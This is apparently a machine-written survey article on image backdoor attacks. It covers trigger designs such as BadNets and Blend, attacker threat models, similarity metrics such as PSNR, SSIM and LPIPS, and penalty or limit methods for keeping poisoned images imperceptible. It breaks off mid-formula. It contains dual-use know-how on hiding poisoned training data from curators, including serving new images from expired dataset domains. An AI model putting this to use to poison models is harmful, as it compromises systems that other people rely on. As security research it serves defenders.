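# Visual-similarity constraints in image backdoor attacks: how poisoned images are kept close to clean ones, and how well they hide

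## What is a backdoored image, and who might look at it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or a person's name. Its makers train it on a large collection of labeled pictures so that it can label new ones. A backdoor attack corrupts this process. The finished model works normally on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a particular alteration, called the trigger, the model returns a label the attacker chose, called the target label. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a few bright pixels in a corner, or a faint pattern across the whole picture.

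A conspicuous trigger can reveal the attack to anyone who looks at the altered images. Many published attacks therefore include a visual-similarity constraint, which is a penalty, bound or other restriction that keeps each altered image looking like its clean original. The benefit to the attacker depends on who looks at which images, and when.

### From trigger to target label

In the usual attack, the attacker picks a trigger and a target label, applies the trigger to a small number of images, gives those images the target label and adds them to the training set. These poisoned images may show quite different things, and the trigger is the only feature they share that predicts their label, so the model learns to respond to it. Later the attacker presents a new image containing the trigger, called a triggered image, and the model returns the target label.

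Here, x is a clean image, treated as an array of pixel values, and T(x) is the same image after the attacker has altered it. The residual, T(x) − x, is the change at each pixel. Two early attacks have very different residuals.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a visible mark. They first altered images from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, by brightening either one pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in the originals. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong target digit. The model's error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the target label. They then trained a detector for US traffic signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, as the trigger. The detector classified 90.3% of the triggered stop signs as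 speed-limit signs. When they photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A patch of this kind has a simple formula, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) give in *Deep Learning Backdoors*. Let p be the pattern and m a mask that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else. Then

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Subtracting x gives the residual m ⊙ (p − x). It is zero outside the patch, and inside it can be as large as the pixel scale allows. A 3 × 3 patch on a 32 × 32 image touches 9 of 1,024 pixels.

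The other attack, now usually called Blend, lays a second picture over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, defined it as

T(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x,

where k is the overlaid picture and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The residual is α(k − x). Nearly every pixel changes, but none by more than α times the pixel scale, so at α = 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 255 the largest possible change is about 26 levels. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise as overlays. At α = 0.2 the cartoon showed up clearly, like a watermark, while the noise was still hard to notice. The limit on the change per pixel was the same for both.

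Chen and colleagues also used different strengths for training and attack. They added 115 face photographs, overlaid with the noise at α = 0.2, to a training set of around 600,000. The trained model gave triggered photographs the target label 53.74% of the time at that same strength and 97.43% of the time at α = 0.5. An attacker can therefore poison the data with a faint trigger and later present a strong one, so anyone who calls an attack invisible has to specify whether they mean the poisoned images, the triggered images or both.

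### How researchers score an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) collected the rates used in about twenty papers, which ranged from 0.5% to 50%.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. For a model f and target label t, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

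ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where y is the true label. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the rate over all test images instead. On ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would then score about 10%. Chen and colleagues had a stricter rule and counted a success only when the model's confidence exceeded 0.85. Differences of a few points between papers may therefore come from the definition alone.

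Benign accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images. The attacker wants it to match the accuracy of a model trained without a backdoor, since an unexplained drop would be the easiest sign for a user to notice.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) reran both attacks under a common protocol in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. The figures below are for ResNet18, a standard image network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Imagenette also has ten classes, but its photographs are larger.

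| Attack | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 benign accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Imagenette benign accuracy | Imagenette ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7% | – | 87.7% | – |
| BadNets | 5% | 94.5% | 100% | 88.3% | 100% |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 94.7% | 100% | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Blend | 5% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 88.6% | 98.9% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 88.6% | 73.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.3% means 150 images. Accuracy on clean images hardly changes, and on Imagenette the backdoored models score slightly higher than the clean one, so a user can't tell from this accuracy that a model is backdoored. Blend loses more of its success than BadNets does when few images are poisoned, though the two triggers differ in many ways besides visibility.

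Both attacks are usually dirty-label attacks, in which a poisoned image carries a wrong label, such as "bird" on a photograph of a truck. Abad and colleagues call this the most popular setting in the literature. In a clean-label attack, the label matches the image. Turner and colleagues found that the plain patch attack fails if the attacker poisons only correctly labelled images. A model can classify a bird photograph from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. Clean-label attackers therefore have to alter their images further.

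### What the attacker controls

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by whether the victim uses an outside dataset, training service or finished model. The attacker's power grows in that order.

An attacker who can only add data publishes a poisoned dataset or slips images into someone else's. Chen and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, who knows neither the victim's model nor the rest of the training set. The victim then has every poisoned image and can take time to inspect or filter them.

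An attacker who controls the training is in a much better position. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a network design and training data to an outside firm, gets back the trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a held-out set reaches an agreed level. The held-out images are clean, so a backdoored model passes. The firm can change the images, labels and training procedure, and the customer never has to see a poisoned image.

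An attacker who supplies a finished model has the most freedom and can even edit the weights by hand. DFBA, one of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compared, uses no poisoned images.

Keeping poisoned images close to their originals therefore matters mainly to the attacker who can only add data. The other two attackers don't share their poisoned images, if they have any, so outsiders see only the triggered images. But these two can also make a trigger faint most easily, because they can adjust the trigger and the model together. When a paper reports a very faint trigger, it therefore matters which attacker the paper assumes.

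The scheme does not cover an attack described by Li, Ma and colleagues, in which malicious code hidden in a software library makes poisoned images during the victim's own training run. The attacker does not touch the stored data or the model, so anyone who inspected the dataset would find nothing wrong with it.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Only 6.6% reported that outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% that outsiders could access both the training data and the inputs of the running system, as a data-poisoning backdoor requires. By contrast, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, meaning they trained them further on their own data. Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers, 20 assumed an attacker who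 alters 10–30% of the training data, a range that was rare in practice. The respondents were volunteers describing their own projects in 2023, and an outsider can also poison public images before a company collects them, so 6.6% probably understates exposure. The survey still suggests that attackers more often have a chance to supply a model than to poison training data.

### Who sees the images

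An annotator sees an image before it has a label. An attacker who supplies only images, and leaves an honest annotator to label them, can get wrong labels into the data only if the annotator makes a mistake. This is the natural setting for a clean-label attack, where the poisoned image must look like an ordinary member of the target class.

A dataset curator has both the images and their labels, and can sort the images before looking at them. An operator, such as a guard beside a face-recognition gate, sees triggered images once the system is running, perhaps with the model's answer next to them, but many classifiers run with nobody watching.

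People who look at a backdoored image normally don't have the original. The attacker knows the residual, but a curator has only T(x) and must judge whether it looks like an ordinary picture. Similarity to the original helps T(x) pass that test indirectly, because a near-copy of an ordinary photograph also looks ordinary. An image with a large residual can pass too. Chen and colleagues also used a pair of glasses as a trigger, and a guard has no reason to be suspicious of a man in reading glasses.

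In a dirty-label attack, a reviewer can spot a poisoned image by its wrong label, whatever its pixels look like. Turner and colleagues tested this on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned with the plain patch attack. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, used it to rank the full set by how badly each label fitted, and inspected the worst cases by hand. They found about 20 poisoned images among the top 300, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The ranking depends mostly on the wrong labels, so a fainter trigger should do little to keep an image off the list.

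A faint trigger may still help the attacker after a curator has found some of the mislabelled images. If twenty of them had the same black-and-white corner pattern, the curator would have evidence of an attack. Without a visible pattern, they look like careless labelling, which large datasets contain anyway. A curator who therefore deleted only the images already found would leave most of the poison in place.

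The formal account that Li, Jiang and colleagues give of the attacker's problem passes over this. They have the attacker minimise

R_s + λ₁·R_b + λ₂·R_p,

where R_s is the error rate on clean images, R_b the rate at which triggered images miss their target, and R_p the "perceivable risk", the share of altered images that a person or a program can detect. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two count. BadNets and Blend correspond to λ₂ = 0, since neither includes a term for visibility in its objective. A visual-similarity constraint amounts to raising λ₂. But R_p is a function of the image alone, so no weight on it, however large, takes account of a wrong label. Li, Jiang and colleagues make the point themselves in their discussion of invisible triggers: an inspector can still compare each image with its label.

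Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that no one can check billions of images by hand. LAION-5B, a public list of web images with captions, has five billion entries, and one person looking at an image every second, day and night, would need about 158 years to see them all. Carlini and colleagues conclude that attacks on uncurated data do not need to be stealthy in the way earlier attacks tried to be, at least to human viewers, though software can go through all the images.

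Even if a curator inspects every image, users may train on different ones. Datasets of this kind are often lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and serve new images from the old addresses. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. The new images need not resemble the ones the curator approved. They propose publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, so that users can check that they have the same file as the curator. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so the check catches invisible alterations as well as obvious ones, but it also rejects images that a website has resized or recompressed for harmless reasons.

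## How is the difference between an altered image and its original measured?

Attackers cannot calculate R_p, the detectable share of altered images, from the pixels alone, so they instead score the difference between a clean image x and its altered version x′ = T(x). The simplest scores depend only on the residual, x′ − x. Others compare the two images region by region or compare the features that a neural network extracts from them. These scores often differ on which of two alterations is smaller, so an attacker can keep one score low and leave another high.

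### Scores computed from the residual

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. Let n be the number of values and r_i the change in the i-th value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three norms, which are measures of overall size, are in common use:

ℓ1 = Σ |r_i|, the total change

ℓ2 = √(Σ r_i²), which gives large changes extra weight

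ℓ∞ = max |r_i|, the largest single change

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change, Σ r_i² / n. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts it to decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE),

where L is the largest possible pixel value, here 1. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and each extra 10 dB means that MSE has fallen to a tenth. For images of one size, ℓ2, MSE and PSNR always rank alterations in the same order.

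Suppose one attacker changes every value in the image by 8/255, and another changes a 3 × 3 patch by 0.5 in all three colours.

| Alteration | Values changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | 30.1 dB |
| A 3 × 3 patch by 0.5 | 27 | 13.5 | 2.60 | 0.5 | 26.6 dB |

The patch's ℓ1 score is one-seventh that of the diffuse change, but the diffuse change scores lower on the other measures. Penalising ℓ1 therefore favours compact, strong triggers, while limiting ℓ∞ favours faint ones spread over the whole image. *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) limits ℓ∞, so that each value in a poisoned image stays within a small ε of the corresponding value in the clean image it is meant to resemble.

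A limit on ℓ∞ also guarantees a minimum PSNR. If no value changes by more than 8/255, MSE cannot exceed (8/255)², so PSNR is at least 30.1 dB. Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowers the guaranteed minimum to 24.0 dB. The reverse doesn't hold, since an image can have a high PSNR even if a few pixels changed from black to white.

PSNR also depends on image size. The same 3 × 3 patch on a 224 × 224 image has the same three norms as before, but MSE averages over 150,528 values, so PSNR rises from 26.6 to 43.5 dB. This makes PSNR figures hard to compare across datasets with different image sizes.

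None of these scores depends on where the changes are. Scattering the 27 altered values across the image would leave every score the same, although a few specks look quite different from a solid square. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blur changes an image's appearance a lot but ℓ2 only a little. Small shifts do the opposite. If a 32 × 32 picture has a black left half and a white right half, moving the boundary by one pixel changes 96 values by the full scale, so ℓ2 is 9.8 and PSNR is 15.1 dB. Both are far worse than for either alteration in the table, although the picture still shows a black half and a white half.

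The residual scores also weight the three colours equally. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, found that people notice changes in blue less than changes in other colours. They therefore changed the strength of the Blend overlay from 0.2 in every colour to 0.2 in red, 0.1 in green and 0.3 in blue. If the overlay differs from the image equally in all three colours, this leaves ℓ1 unchanged and raises ℓ2 by 8%. PSNR gets slightly worse, even though some of the change has moved from green to blue, where people are least likely to notice it.

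### Comparing regions: SSIM and its relatives

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images one small window at a time. Let μ and μ′ be the average pixel values in a window of the clean and the altered image, σ² and σ′² the variances, and c the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. Then

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)].

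The factors with C₁ compare brightness, and those with C₂ compare contrast and structure. Both constants prevent division by zero. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) gives their usual values as (0.01L)² and (0.03L)², which are 0.0001 and 0.0009 when pixel values range from 0 to 1 (L = 1). The score for the whole image is the average over its windows, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical.

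Because these constants are so small, the score can drop sharply where the image is flat or dark. The table below applies the formula to four windows in which every value changes by 8/255, so all four have the same ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and PSNR.

| Window in the clean image | Direction of the change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Flat mid-grey | All values up | 0.998 |
| Flat black | All values up | 0.09 |
| Flat mid-grey | Half up, half down, at random | 0.48 |
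| Strong texture (standard deviation 0.2) | Half up, half down, at random | 0.99 |

The difference between the last two rows agrees with human vision, since people see noise more easily on a plain wall than on gravel. The second row disagrees with it, because SSIM falls sharply even though the window has only gone from black to very nearly black. Pictures with large black areas, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, can therefore get a poor SSIM from a change that few viewers would notice.

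Averaging over the whole image causes the opposite error, because a strong change in one corner barely lowers the score. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same SSIM on CIFAR-10 photographs for a white 3 × 3 patch (0.942) and for WaNet (0.943), an attack that slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern.

The perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) lines up the two images by shifting, rotating or tilting one of them as a whole, and then computes SSIM. This removes the penalty for a simple shift, but aligning the whole image can't undo a warp that bends different parts in different directions. Like SSIM, PASS averages over the whole image. Li, Xue and colleagues report 0.971 on CIFAR-10 for a small visible pattern from BadNets, and 0.9997 for their own hidden trigger.

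Gradient magnitude similarity deviation (GMSD) compares edges. At each pixel, it measures how steeply brightness changes in each image and scores how closely the two slopes match. GMSD is the standard deviation of these pixel scores, so identical images get 0. It responds strongly to damage in one area, but adding the same amount to every pixel also gives 0 because the slopes don't change. To choose which images to poison, Wu and colleagues add a whole-image trigger to each candidate and keep the images with the lowest GMSD. They use MSE for small patches but not for whole-image triggers, because they consider it insensitive to severe local distortion.

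Perceptual hashing gives a much coarser comparison. A typical method shrinks the image to a small greyscale thumbnail and turns its broad pattern of light and dark into a code of perhaps 64 bits. The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ between their codes. Unlike the cryptographic hash that Carlini and colleagues proposed for checking downloads, this code usually changes little or not at all when an image is resized or compressed. A faint trigger or a tiny patch usually also has little or no effect on it, so perceptual hashing can find near-copies of an image but is a poor measure of how well a trigger hides.

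### Comparing features: LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses a network already trained on another task, usually classifying photographs. Each layer turns an image into a grid with a list of numbers, called features, at each position. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns.

To compute LPIPS, a program runs both images through the network and rescales the features at each position to a total length of 1. It then subtracts one image's features from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight, squares and adds the results, averages over the positions in each layer, and sums over the layers:

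LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖ w_l ⊙ (f_lp − f′_lp) ‖².

Here f_lp and f′_lp are the rescaled features of the two images at position p of layer l, N_l is the number of positions in that layer, and w_l holds the weights. The most common version keeps the network fixed and fits only the weights w_l to human judgements. With the VGG network, there are 1,472 of these weights.

The LPIPS score depends on the network used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues tried VGG, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, and each has its own scale, so 0.02 from one isn't the same as 0.02 from another. The score also depends on image size. In AlexNet, the grid for a 32 × 32 image shrinks to a single position in the last three of the five layers used for the score, so those layers can't register where in the image a change lies. Enlarging the image first gives a different score.

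Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification also tended to give similarity scores that matched human judgements better, with a correlation of 0.64. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that this relationship can reverse, with more accurate classifiers giving worse scores.

### How well the scores match human judgement

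Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to test such scores. In the main test, people saw a 64 × 64 patch of a photograph with two distorted versions, and chose the one closer to the original. Each score received credit according to how many people had made the same choice. Random guessing would get 50%, and a typical person 73.9%. SSIM got 63.1%, no better than plain ℓ2 at 63.2%, while features from AlexNet got 68.9% even before anyone fitted the weights.

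The advantage of LPIPS varies with the distortion. Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, break down the results on the same BAPPS data by distortion type. On traditional distortions such as noise, blur and shifts, LPIPS with AlexNet scored 74.0% and PSNR 57.3%. On distortions produced by neural networks, LPIPS scored 82.4% and PSNR 80.1%. On colourised photographs, PSNR scored slightly higher than LPIPS, 62.5% to 61.9%, and SSIM was close to guessing at 52.2%. Many attackers use a neural network to write the trigger into the image, and for those attacks LPIPS may improve on PSNR less than its reputation suggests, though none of these judgements were collected on backdoor triggers.

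Seidler and colleagues also tested the scores on two other collections of human ratings, PieAPP and PIPAL. The results for these two are rank correlations, where 1 means a score gives the same order as people did and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Score | BAPPS, agreement | PieAPP, rank correlation | PIPAL, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 60.3% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| GMSD | 62.4% | 0.26 | 0.58 |
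| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 68.6% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.57 |

LPIPS with AlexNet scores highest on all three collections, but the much simpler GMSD does about as well on PIPAL. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.43, between LPIPS and the order in which people ranked AI-generated images by similarity. Adjusting LPIPS to human rankings raised the correlation to 0.52.

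In most of these tests, people judge which of two distortions is worse, whereas an attacker needs to know whether anyone will notice a single faint one. Zhang and colleagues came closer to that question in a second test, where they showed people an original and a distorted patch for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted pairs. The scores that did well in the first test generally did well in this one too, with a correlation of 0.93. This supports using LPIPS to rank alterations by visibility, but does not give a value below which people stop noticing them.

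All these scores handle shifts and rotations poorly. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people pairs of 256 × 256 images side by side and told them that one might have moved. People called the pair identical 80.7% of the time when the shift was one pixel and 93.3% of the time when there was no shift. Ghildyal and Liu then moved both distorted versions in the BAPPS comparisons by one pixel relative to the original. On 64 × 64 images, this changed which version scored as closer to the original in 12.3% of cases for ℓ2, 13.1% for SSIM and 6.8% for LPIPS. On 256 × 256 images the rates were 3.6%, 3.2% and 2.8%, so LPIPS lost most of its advantage. Redesigning the network behind LPIPS cut its rate on the larger images to 0.7%, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the network's design. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual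 Quality Metric* (2020) also found LPIPS less affected by small shifts than multi-scale SSIM, though not immune.

Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, compared the scores with the limits of human vision. They measured how much distortion people need before they can pick the altered image out of a pair 75% of the time. They then used a database of human ratings to convert the scores to a common scale, and calculated the rotation or enlargement at which each score reaches that limit. People noticed a rotation at about 3.6 degrees. On the large photographs of ImageNet, SSIM and LPIPS both reached the limit at about 0.15 degrees, so they greatly exaggerate how visible a small rotation is. LPIPS can also understate how visible a change is. People noticed an enlargement of 3%, but on CIFAR-10 images LPIPS reached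 the limit only at about 6%. None of the six scores they tested matched human perception in every test.

A poor PSNR or SSIM is therefore weak evidence that people would notice the change when an attack warps an image. For attacks that add a pattern, the main danger is that the image scores well even though the mark is visible.

### How LPIPS can be fooled

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so small, carefully chosen changes to an image can mislead it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that changes people don't notice often change which of two images LPIPS and similar metrics rate as closer to the original. The paper also describes earlier work that produced images that closely resembled their originals but had a large LPIPS distance from them.

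An attacker would benefit more from the opposite failure, a low LPIPS on an image that looks wrong. Seidler and colleagues produced this failure, though not as an attack, by adjusting the pixels of a distorted image to minimise LPIPS relative to a target photograph. The score fell to a level that normally goes with imperceptible differences, but visible artefacts covered the result. The researchers note that developers usually combine LPIPS with ℓ1 or ℓ2 to suppress such artefacts.

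This matters for any attack that uses LPIPS as a reconstruction loss, the training penalty on differences from the original. Training then favors images with good LPIPS scores, including any that still look different from the original. If researchers then report LPIPS as evidence of invisibility, they are testing the attack with the same score it was trained to optimize. A different score or a panel of viewers would be a more independent check.

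### No agreed limit for "imperceptible"

Papers set very different limits on LPIPS. Abad, Franch and colleagues search for new patterns that activate an existing backdoor, and call the results imperceptible at values up to 0.29. They cite a rule that people notice differences above 0.5. Yet the easily visible white patch in the same paper has an LPIPS of only 0.018 on CIFAR-10. Li, Xue and colleagues report 0.0238 for the small BadNets pattern, which they use as an example of a visible trigger, and 0.00014 for their own trigger. Both visible triggers would count as invisible under a limit of 0.29, or even 0.03.

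The two papers can be compared only roughly, because Abad, Franch and colleagues used AlexNet, while Li, Xue and colleagues describe LPIPS in terms of VGG. The first paper also seems inconsistent. It describes the triggers of the Input-Aware attack as perceptible, although their LPIPS on CIFAR-10 is 0.236, lower than that of some patterns it calls imperceptible. Those patterns have an SSIM between about 0.16 and 0.27, which would normally suggest severe damage. Both scores also barely change when the ℓ∞ limit rises from 8/255 to 32/255. On CIFAR-10, for example, LPIPS stays near 0.13 for most of the attacks. A fourfold increase in the permitted change should normally change the scores, so these values are weak support for any limit.

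Work on watermarks and photo protection, which also aims to alter images without spoiling them, has no common limit either. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) describes considerable distortion in a face at an LPIPS of about 0.15, but much less visible damage in a picture of an object with a similar score. People may well be more sensitive to changes in faces, in which case one limit would not work for both. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which alters personal photographs to prevent their misuse in video generators, compares six methods with LPIPS values between 0.19 and 0.27. Its own method has the lowest SSIM of the six. The paper attributes this to colour changes that people notice less than SSIM implies, which is plausible but also favours its own method.

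*Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) calls PSNR values between 30 and 50 dB satisfactory. By that convention, the diffuse change of 8/255 just passes. The same 3 × 3 patch fails on a 32 × 32 image but passes easily on a 224 × 224 one.

Reporting several scores does not settle which alteration is stealthier, because the scores can disagree. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) measured common image manipulations with SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR and found no consistent order from least to most damaging. Measurements by Abad, Franch and colleagues show the same problem for triggers. On CIFAR-10, Blend has a far worse SSIM than the white patch, 0.495 against 0.942, but almost the same LPIPS, 0.019 against 0.018. On the larger images of TinyImageNet, Blend still has the worse SSIM, 0.751 against 0.937, but a much better LPIPS, 0.015 against 0.107. Whether Blend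 or the patch counts as stealthier depends on the score and the dataset. A score can support the claim that one version of a trigger is fainter than another on the same images, with the same network and settings, but a claim that people cannot see the trigger needs a test with people.

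## How does an attack keep its visible changes small?

Attackers can use similarity scores to design a trigger as well as to grade the result. Some attacks penalise visible change during training. Others limit how much any image may change, or allow only one kind of change that people tend to overlook, such as a slight warp. Several attacks combine two of these methods.

### A penalty on visible change

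With a penalty, the attacker trains the trigger to minimise

total loss = attack loss + λ · D(x, T(x)),

where D is a visual distance such as MSE or LPIPS. The attack loss is high when the model fails to give triggered images the target label. The weight λ sets the price of visible change. A stronger trigger lowers the total only if the attack loss falls by more than λ times the increase in distance. At λ = 0, visibility costs nothing. If λ is very large, the cheapest solution is to leave the images unchanged, and the attack fails. Attackers look for a useful value in between by trying several and checking the success rate and the images each time.

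A value of λ is hard to interpret without the units of D. MSE is 65,025 times larger on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 than on a scale of 0 to 1, so λ must be 65,025 times smaller to give the same trade-off.

Li, Xue and colleagues used a penalty to design a single pattern, α, which they then added to every image they poisoned. They started from random noise and a model already trained on clean data. In the model's next-to-last layer, they picked the neuron with the greatest weight for the target label and adjusted the noise to make that neuron respond c times as strongly. Their loss is

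θ · |A(α) − c·A(α₀)| + λ · ‖α‖ₚ,

where A is the neuron's response, α₀ the initial noise and ‖α‖ₚ one of three norms of the pattern. The two terms conflict, because a stronger response generally takes a larger pattern. Li, Xue and colleagues therefore concentrated on the response first, then reduced θ and shrank the pattern until its norm reached a chosen value. Finally, they retrained the model on images that had the pattern and the target label.

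The choice of norm changed the method as well as the pattern. With ℓ2, they could follow the loss downhill in small steps, and the result was faint noise across the whole image. The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, so it moves in jumps and gives no slope to follow. They instead removed pixels one at a time, always dropping the one that contributed least to the neuron's response, until only the permitted number remained. With ℓ∞, each training step reduced only the largest value in the pattern and ignored the rest, so the search oscillated between two poor solutions. They replaced this term with

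λ · Σ max(0, αᵢ − ρ),

which penalises every value above a ceiling ρ. Whenever all values fitted under the ceiling, they lowered it by a tenth. The penalty had in effect become a limit that they tightened step by step.

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 version had an attack success rate above 90% at every norm Li, Xue and colleagues tried. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, the rate passed 80% only when the norm exceeded 9. They describe norms below 5 as difficult for people to perceive. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, as their ℓ∞ figures suggest, this is doubtful, because an ℓ2 norm of 5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes every value by about 23 levels out of 255, giving a PSNR of 20.9 dB. Their similarity scores are mixed. On GTSRB, the ℓ∞ trigger had a PASS of 0.890, no better than the 0.892 of a conspicuous trigger from an earlier attack, though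 its LPIPS was slightly lower.

Li, Xue and colleagues added the same pattern to every image, so their penalty limited all the images alike. A trigger generator is harder to control because it produces a different residual for each image. Training minimises the sum of the losses over many images, so small changes to most of them can offset a large change to one. Suppose a generator alters 99 images at a PSNR of 40 dB and one at 20 dB. The average MSE over the hundred still corresponds to 37 dB, although the last image has a hundred times the error of each of the others. Such outliers are likely, because some images need a larger change than others before the model gives them the target label. For those images, a larger change may reduce the attack loss by more than it increases the penalty. Because the penalty limits only the average change, a curator may happen to look at an image that was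 altered much more than the rest.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FFCBA*, combine a penalty with a limit. Their generator adds a residual T to each image, and two parts of its loss push the features of the altered image towards those of the target class. The third part is the visual loss,

Σ [P − PSNR(x, x + T)] / P, with ‖T‖∞ ≤ ε for every image,

where P is a PSNR threshold. They left out SSIM because computing it repeatedly slows training, and LPIPS because it can affect the features of the trigger. The second reason makes sense, because the generator works by changing an image's features, and a penalty on LPIPS would oppose that directly.

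The printed formula has no cut-off at P, even though P is called a "threshold". Each term equals 1 − PSNR/P, so the penalty keeps falling as an image gets closer to the original, even after its PSNR passes P. Changing P only rescales the penalty's weight. Because the penalty averages PSNR in decibels, it also does little to discourage large changes to a few images. Two images at 30 dB have the same average PSNR as one at 20 dB and one at 40 dB, although the second pair has five times the average MSE. In this design, only the ℓ∞ limit prevents a single image from getting much worse than the rest.

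Yin and colleagues varied γ, the weight of the visual loss, which has the same role as λ. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for two versions of the attack. FSBA trains the generator for each class on that class's own images, and FMBA trains it first on images from the other classes.

| γ | FSBA PSNR | FSBA LPIPS | FSBA ASR | FMBA PSNR | FMBA LPIPS | FMBA ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
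| 0 | 22.4 dB | 0.047 | 99.9% | 21.3 dB | 0.056 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 26.4 dB | 0.021 | 99.8% | 25.0 dB | 0.041 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.5 dB | 0.009 | 99.7% | 31.0 dB | 0.007 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 32.5 dB | 0.006 | 99.0% | 33.5 dB | 0.002 | 100% |

The penalty cut the MSE by at least 90% and lowered attack success by less than one percentage point. LPIPS also improved, although it was not part of the loss. FMBA kept its high PSNR even though its generator's final round of training omits the visual loss. None of the tested weights was high enough to make the attack start failing, so the table does not show how faint these triggers could become.

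Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, use a penalty that does stop at a threshold. For PSNR it is

max(0, λ₁ − average PSNR),

where λ₁ is the required value and the average covers all the poisoned images. SSIM and LPIPS have similar terms. When their search compares two candidate triggers, one that meets all three thresholds always beats one that does not, so the thresholds work as strict limits, but only on averages.

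### A limit on every image

An attacker can instead require every altered image to stay within a set distance of its original. Training then does not penalize changes within that limit, so it does not push them to be smaller.

Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA*, set such a limit on a generator g that adds a residual to each image:

T(x) = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε for every x.

A generator can be designed to keep its changes within the limit ε. For example, if its last step outputs only numbers between −1 and 1, multiplying them by ε keeps every change between −ε and ε, even on images the generator has never processed.

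Earlier attackers usually fixed the trigger first and then trained the classifier to respond to it. Doan and colleagues train the generator and the classifier f together. The classifier minimises

Σ [ a · L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + b · L(f(T(xᵢ)), t) ],

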